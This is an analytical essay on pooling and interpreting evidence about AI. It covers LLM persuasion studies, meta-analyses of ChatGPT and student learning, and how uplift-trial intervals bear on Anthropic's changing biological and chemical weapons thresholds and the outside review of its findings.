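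Hölbling and colleagues conclude that LLMs persuade about as well as people on average, but that their success depends strongly on context. An I² of 76% doesn't by itself support the word "strongly". From the published interval and sample sizes, I estimate a τ of about 0.1 and a prediction interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.3. In a new study, either LLMs or people could be more persuasive, probably by a modest margin.

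They then looked for features that might explain the variation. The LLM used, the format (a single message or a conversation) and the subject each made no significant difference when tested alone. When they put all three into one model, it explained 82% of the variation between studies, and several features became significant. In that model, single messages were 0.49 standard deviations less persuasive than conversations, compared with 0.05 when format was tested alone.

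Hölbling and colleagues warn that the combined model may be overfitted. The problem is serious because each of the seven studies in their table has its own combination of LLM, format and subject, and the model has six parameters. The model can therefore come close to reproducing every study's average result, whatever the real causes. It also implies that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. For a conversation with Claude on a subject outside health and politics, it predicts a slight advantage for humans (0.442 − 0.271 − 0.236 = −0.065). The only study with that combination reported that the LLM was more persuasive than people with a financial incentive, so either the model fits that study badly or the coding in the analysis differs from the table.

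The tests for missing studies disagreed. Egger's test was significant (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues interpret this as a low risk of publication bias, which is more than either test can show. They also had to leave out four papers whose authors did not supply the necessary statistics. The pooled effect remained non-significant when any one study was left out and when the analysis was limited to peer-reviewed work.

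The more important gap is in what they recorded about each study. Their list of features includes the participants, the length of the messages and where the participants came from, but not how skilled the human persuaders were. A later set of experiments shows how much this matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with five groups of people, who each tried to change strangers' views on British political issues in a text conversation. The table gives AI's lead in percentage points on a 100-point scale of agreement:

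| Human persuaders | AI's lead, using AI results from all three studies | AI's lead, using AI results from the same study |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 8.2 | – |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 | – |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | – |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | – | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had researched the issues for about eight hours each. AI's lead over them was slightly more than half its lead over random workers. This difference would appear as unexplained variation in a meta-analysis that recorded both groups as "human".

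The two figures for elite debaters also illustrate a drawback of pooling. Using the AI results from all three studies adds data, but it compares debaters from one study with AI results that come partly from the others, where conditions may have differed. Using only the AI results from the debaters' own study compares randomly assigned groups, so I would report that figure, 6.0 points, first.

AI may have done better here than in the meta-analysis because the models were newer or because the format was different. The skill of the human persuaders can't explain the difference, since stronger opponents should have reduced AI's lead. In the meta-analysis, 7 of the 12 effects came from single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for elite debaters, and made far more factual claims. When they limited AI to human speed and length, its lead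 over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). An LLM that sends only one message of limited length can't benefit from writing faster and at greater length.

The two papers may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If people's agreement scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, a lead of 4.6 points would be 0.15 standard deviations and a lead of 8.2 would be 0.27. Both would fall inside the prediction interval of the earlier meta-analysis, so its near-zero average doesn't rule out leads of this size in a particular setting.

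A meta-analysis that includes these experiments needs separate averages for immediate opinions, lasting opinions and donations, because the results depend on the outcome and when it was measured. Five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and its lead over humans was 1.5 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

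### Does ChatGPT help students learn?

Education has more studies, but their outcomes and control groups are less clear. *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 articles and pooled 62 of them, finding an average effect of 0.70 standard deviations. Wang and Fan pooled 51 studies and reported 0.87. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, point out that these figures would make ChatGPT more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, which are built only to teach.

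One explanation is that some studies tested students while they were using ChatGPT. Lawson and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, where scores usually rise but don't show that anyone has learned more. Suppose ChatGPT raises scores by 0.9 standard deviations when students can use it during the test and by 0.1 when they can't. If three-quarters of the studies allowed it, the average effect would be 0.70, which would overstate learning sevenfold and understate the gain while students are using ChatGPT.

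Both meta-analyses called their outcome "performance", but Lawson and colleagues argue that this criticism still applies because Deng and colleagues asked about learning in their title, and Wang and Fan recommended ChatGPT for wide use in schools to support learning. Performance with ChatGPT is a legitimate outcome if students will always have it, but it can't show what they know without it.

The control groups cause a separate problem. Lawson and colleagues checked whether students with and without ChatGPT had the same teaching methods, practice with the test and study time. Many studies changed the teaching along with the technology, and others did not give enough information to tell. Studies that favoured ChatGPT often had both problems. If students with ChatGPT also get more feedback and an extra hour of practice, the trial measures the combined effect of all three, and a teacher could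 provide the feedback and practice without ChatGPT.

Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had already criticised Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis on similar grounds. They argue that the pooled figure could be too high or too low, so their criticism doesn't imply that ChatGPT has no benefit. Weidlich is also an author of the later paper, so the two critiques are not fully independent.

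Deng and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, but they acknowledged weak baseline controls, simple measures of learning and poorly justified sample sizes in their article. Their meta-analysis still appears to stand, but *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* retracted Wang and Fan's on 22 April 2026, after Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic raised concerns about discrepancies in the analysis. According to the *Retraction Note* (2026), the editor no longer had confidence in the article's conclusions, and Wang and Fan did not respond to the journal's correspondence about the retraction.

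Two preprints had criticised the article on different grounds. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reports many mistakes in copying data from the original studies. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* argues that the benefit disappears after a correction for missing studies. If the second preprint used the article's published numbers, its result is hard to rely on, because correcting for missing studies doesn't fix wrong data. The retraction removes the pooled figure of 0.87 from the evidence, but a reviewer can still assess the 51 original studies one by one.

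### A rule for deciding

The following steps would have prevented most of these problems:

1. Write down the question that the average should answer, using the entries of the target quantity, and name a decision that depends on it. If nobody needs the average, don't calculate it.
2. Leave out any study that would not help to answer the question even if it had a million participants. A flawless trial of open-book performance, for example, can't show how much students remember.
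3. Make separate groups for comparators or outcomes that differ in ways that matter for the decision.
4. Count the independent studies left in each group, and use the table below.
5. Repeat the analysis without each study in turn, and with any other outcome that fits the question. If the conclusion changes, report the studies separately.

| Independent studies | What to report |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | Each result separately, with an average only if the studies followed nearly the same protocol |
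| 5 to 9 | Each result, and a random-effects average with a Hartung-Knapp interval |
| 10 or more | The same, with a prediction interval, a test for small-study effects, and at most one explanatory feature for every ten studies |

The threshold of ten follows Brini and Leung's advice, while the lower ones are my own judgement. Brini and Leung also recommend registering this plan and the inclusion rules before collecting the studies.

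By this rule, I would not pool the three biology trials. The three experiments on political attitudes by Hackenburg and colleagues are much better candidates, because people rated their agreement on the same scale and platform before and after a text conversation. If Active Site repeats its laboratory trial with the same tasks but newer models, pooling the two trials would be possible but probably unwise, because they would measure the effects of different AI systems and the change between them would be more useful than their average.

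## Apply the estimate to a safety threshold

Developers use estimates like these to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. Many set thresholds in advance, each describing a dangerous capability and what the company will do if a model has it. Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that the model lacked a capability, which is harder than failing to find it.

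### Ruling in and ruling out

Suppose a threshold is an effect of size T, and a study's 95% interval for the effect runs from L to U. If L is above T, the study shows that the model has crossed the threshold. If U is below T, the study rules this out. If T lies between L and U, the study can't determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. "No significant difference" means only that the interval includes zero effect, so U could still be above T.

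When a developer is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold, its decision should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If leaving out needed safeguards would be 49 times as harmful as adding needless ones, safeguards are worth adding whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 ÷ (1 + 49), or 2%. A study that merely fails to find an effect will rarely bring that chance below 2%.

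Anthropic's "rule-out" tests are early proxies for a threshold and are informative mainly when a model fails them. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was approaching or surpassing high scores on these tests, and that confidently ruling out the next thresholds was becoming harder. For the threshold on automating AI research, Anthropic also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

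Anthropic also tested several versions of Opus 4.5 from different stages of training and used the highest score. This is sensible for ruling out a capability, because any error will probably make the model look too capable. It would be a poor way to show that a model has crossed a threshold, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck.

### What an upper bound of 2.62 excludes

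In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the rate of completing the three core tasks with LLMs, divided by the rate without them, had a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval excludes a fivefold effect but not a twofold one.

The data rule out a fivefold effect fairly confidently, but whether that is enough depends on how much certainty the decision requires. Only nine people completed the sequence, five of them without LLMs. If LLMs really made success five times as likely, the chance that at least five of the nine would be in the control group is slightly less than 1%. That is low enough for someone who accepts a 2.5% chance of error, but not for someone who accepts only 0.1%. With so few successes, the upper end of the estimated range also depends on the method used, and a more cautious exact calculation puts it between 3 and 4.

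Ruling out a twofold effect would take a much larger trial. If LLMs made no difference and 6.6% of the control group succeeded, researchers would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance that the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of success rates falls below 2. If the true ratio were 1.4, they would need about 1,500 per group.

The trial's other interval, which ends at 2.62, is for a single typical task. Gains can multiply across tasks, so this interval doesn't rule out a fivefold effect on a whole project. A ratio of 1.71 on each of three tasks would produce that effect.

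We can't tell from either interval whether a model would pass Anthropic's 2025 thresholds for written plans. The company treated a score ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable, but that was a ratio of marks for a plan. The 2.62 is a ratio of the numbers of people who finished laboratory work, so a value below 2.8 doesn't show that the models were safe by Anthropic's standard. A model could raise the marks fourfold without helping anyone finish, or raise them only slightly by correcting the one error that stops most people from finishing. To convert a bound on one outcome into a bound on the other, we would need evidence of how the two effects are related, such as the paired trials described earlier.

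### How Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons changed

Since then, Anthropic has switched from numerical thresholds to verbal ones. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The exact wording of each threshold therefore matters more, and the wording for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons has changed twice since 2025.

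| Date | Whom the model helps | How much it helps | Scale of possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantial uplift to their ability to develop weapons | – |
| February 2026 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | "Significantly help" | Far beyond COVID-19 |
| May 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

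The first row comes from Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the second from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), and the third from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and keeps the wording introduced in version 3.3 on 26 May. Under this wording, the team must be able to use the model to complete the whole project, for which it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists ("e.g., hundreds"). The only reason in the change log is that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

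Under the May wording, the model must provide more help than before, but the weapon can be less harmful. A model that replaced a specialist on a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would meet the new threshold but not the old one.

A footnote to the threshold also sets the baseline, which is a team with access only to the best AI models of 2023. This keeps the baseline fixed as everyday tools improve, but few existing trials match it. Most gave their control groups no LLM, so if the models of 2023 were already useful, those trials overstate the effect that the threshold refers to.

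### The same evidence under two wordings

Suppose a team of engineers wants to design a new kind of refrigerator compressor and needs one of the few hundred people in the world who know how. An AI model cuts the work from three years to one, but the team still needs the specialist. The model has significantly helped the team without substituting for the specialist.

In the expert trial of Claude Opus 4.5, participants scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than with earlier models, but the remaining errors made their plans unworkable. The higher scores suggest significant help, but the unworkable plans are evidence against substitution. The laboratory trial is of little use for either wording because it tested novices on established techniques.

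In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons, and rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the next risk report had concluded by August that Anthropic's newer models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

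Under the February wording, the August judgement would at least have left open whether the models had crossed the threshold. It would not prove that they had, because the uplift might apply only to weapons that fall short of "far beyond" COVID-19. The "not crossed" findings from February and August are therefore based on different thresholds and are not directly comparable. A reviewer should give the policy version beside each finding and, where possible, assess the evidence under both wordings.

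The new wording also needs a different kind of trial, comparing a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist. Researchers would first decide how many points the model's team could trail by and still count as equivalent, say 10 out of 100. If the model's team scored 15 points lower, with an interval from 25 lower to 5 lower, the trial would not rule out substitution, because a gap of 5 points is within the margin. The world has only hundreds of suitable specialists, so a large trial of this kind is probably impossible, which helps explain why developers rely so much on expert judgement.

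### Critics and the company

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that path, when a model could also make an attack much easier for people who already have a specialist. He also argues that developers should sometimes honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to change the rule. He accepts that some thresholds can be relaxed, but thinks the bar for doing so should be much higher, especially when a decision is pending.

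This criticism is hard to dismiss because the new wording took effect two days before Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. The timing doesn't show that the company changed the rule to fit the model, but outsiders can't exclude that possibility.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to write down) as a barrier. If expertise is less of a barrier than developers assume, a threshold based on replacing scarce experts could be triggered too late.

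Anthropic argues that the old thresholds were hard to apply. In the Opus 4.5 card, it attributed much of its uncertainty to a limited understanding of the threat, partly because it lacked access to restricted information about weapons programmes. The new wording specifies the team, the missing expertise and the baseline, so evaluators know more clearly what to test. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic described the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision.

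The new threshold is clearer, but "clarification" understates the change because the new wording alters both the amount of help and the scale of harm. Still, the practical effect is smaller than it might seem. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to at least ASL-3 protections at both of its chemical and biological thresholds. Several Claude models already have those protections because Anthropic treats them as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. For example, *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists that lower threshold as "likely crossed". Crossing the higher one would extend the protections to more uses of the model and commit Anthropic to sharing policy recommendations with governments.

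### The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 does not meet the new threshold for novel weapons. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that it probably doesn't, but had several concerns about how the company reached that conclusion.

The finding depended mostly on experts who judged the model's ideas, technical guidance and strategic sense. The reviewers thought there may have been fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Even if a panel this small finds no serious danger, a large share of similar experts might still find one. The 95% upper limit on that share is 63% if none of three experts finds a serious danger, and 26% if none of ten does.

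The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on designing biological sequences, had underestimated the model. People could spend up to two or three hours on it, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. At the reviewers' own prices of $50 for the tokens and $150 to $250 an hour for a researcher, the ratio would be 6 to 15 if people used all their time, although this leaves out the cost of the model's computing hardware. Because the model had fewer resources by either estimate, a low score on this test is weak evidence that it could not do better with a larger budget.

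The reviewers could not check the evidence Anthropic kept private, and they found no sign that any third party had checked it for chemical and biological risks. Anthropic did give outside evaluators a near-final version of the model, but for testing other risks, such as autonomy. The reviewers' agreement therefore means that the published account supports the conclusion, but it is not a second measurement of the model.

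Reviewers can check more when they have more access. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluators used a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of an earlier Anthropic report. METR's review concerned a different risk, but the Mythos 5.1 reviewers recommend similar access for weapons risks.

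### Carrying a result to newer models and more practised users

Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold usually remains useful for later models if they are at least as capable and have similar safeguards. Evidence that a model has not crossed it goes out of date much faster. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August 2026 report cited the 1.42-fold estimate from the laboratory trial, which tested mid-2025 models.

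If nobody has repeated a trial, we can still use it cautiously. The first step is to state how much the change of model could plausibly multiply the old effect. The second is to widen the interval by adding the uncertainty about that multiplier to the uncertainty from the trial. On a logarithmic scale, we add the two central values and combine the standard errors:

combined standard error = √(SE² from the trial + SE² of the multiplier)

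The main result of the laboratory trial has a standard error of about 0.61 on this scale. If the multiplier is probably between 1 and 3, its central value is √3, or 1.7, and its standard error is 0.28. The combined standard error is 0.67. Here is what different assumptions would imply:

| Assumed multiplier (95% range) | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None, same models and users | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
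| 1 to 2 for a newer model | 1.1 | 0.32 to 3.9 |
| 1 to 3 for a newer model | 1.4 | 0.37 to 5.1 |
| 1 to 3 for a newer model, and 1 to 1.5 for more practised users | 1.7 | 0.44 to 6.4 |

The multipliers are illustrations, and no trial has measured them. Even under a moderate assumption about progress, the 2025 trial can't rule out a fivefold effect. The last row also assumes that practice and better models contribute independently, which may be wrong if newer models need less skill to use.

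The third step is to name in advance a result that would overturn the assumption. For the laboratory trial, molecular cloning is a good task to test, because the models' wrong answers held people back there. Researchers could put the trial's saved questions to a newer model and have experts check the answers. If most of the errors have disappeared, a multiplier of 1 to 2 is no longer safe to assume, and the old upper bound should not support a decision about that model.

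A small trial would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could randomly assign new participants to the old or the new model and compare how many complete the cloning task. With about 35 people per group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold rise from the original trial's 15.6% completion rate. If the developer has retired the old model, researchers could instead repeat the original comparison with an internet-only control group, using enough people to bring the upper end of the interval below the threshold.
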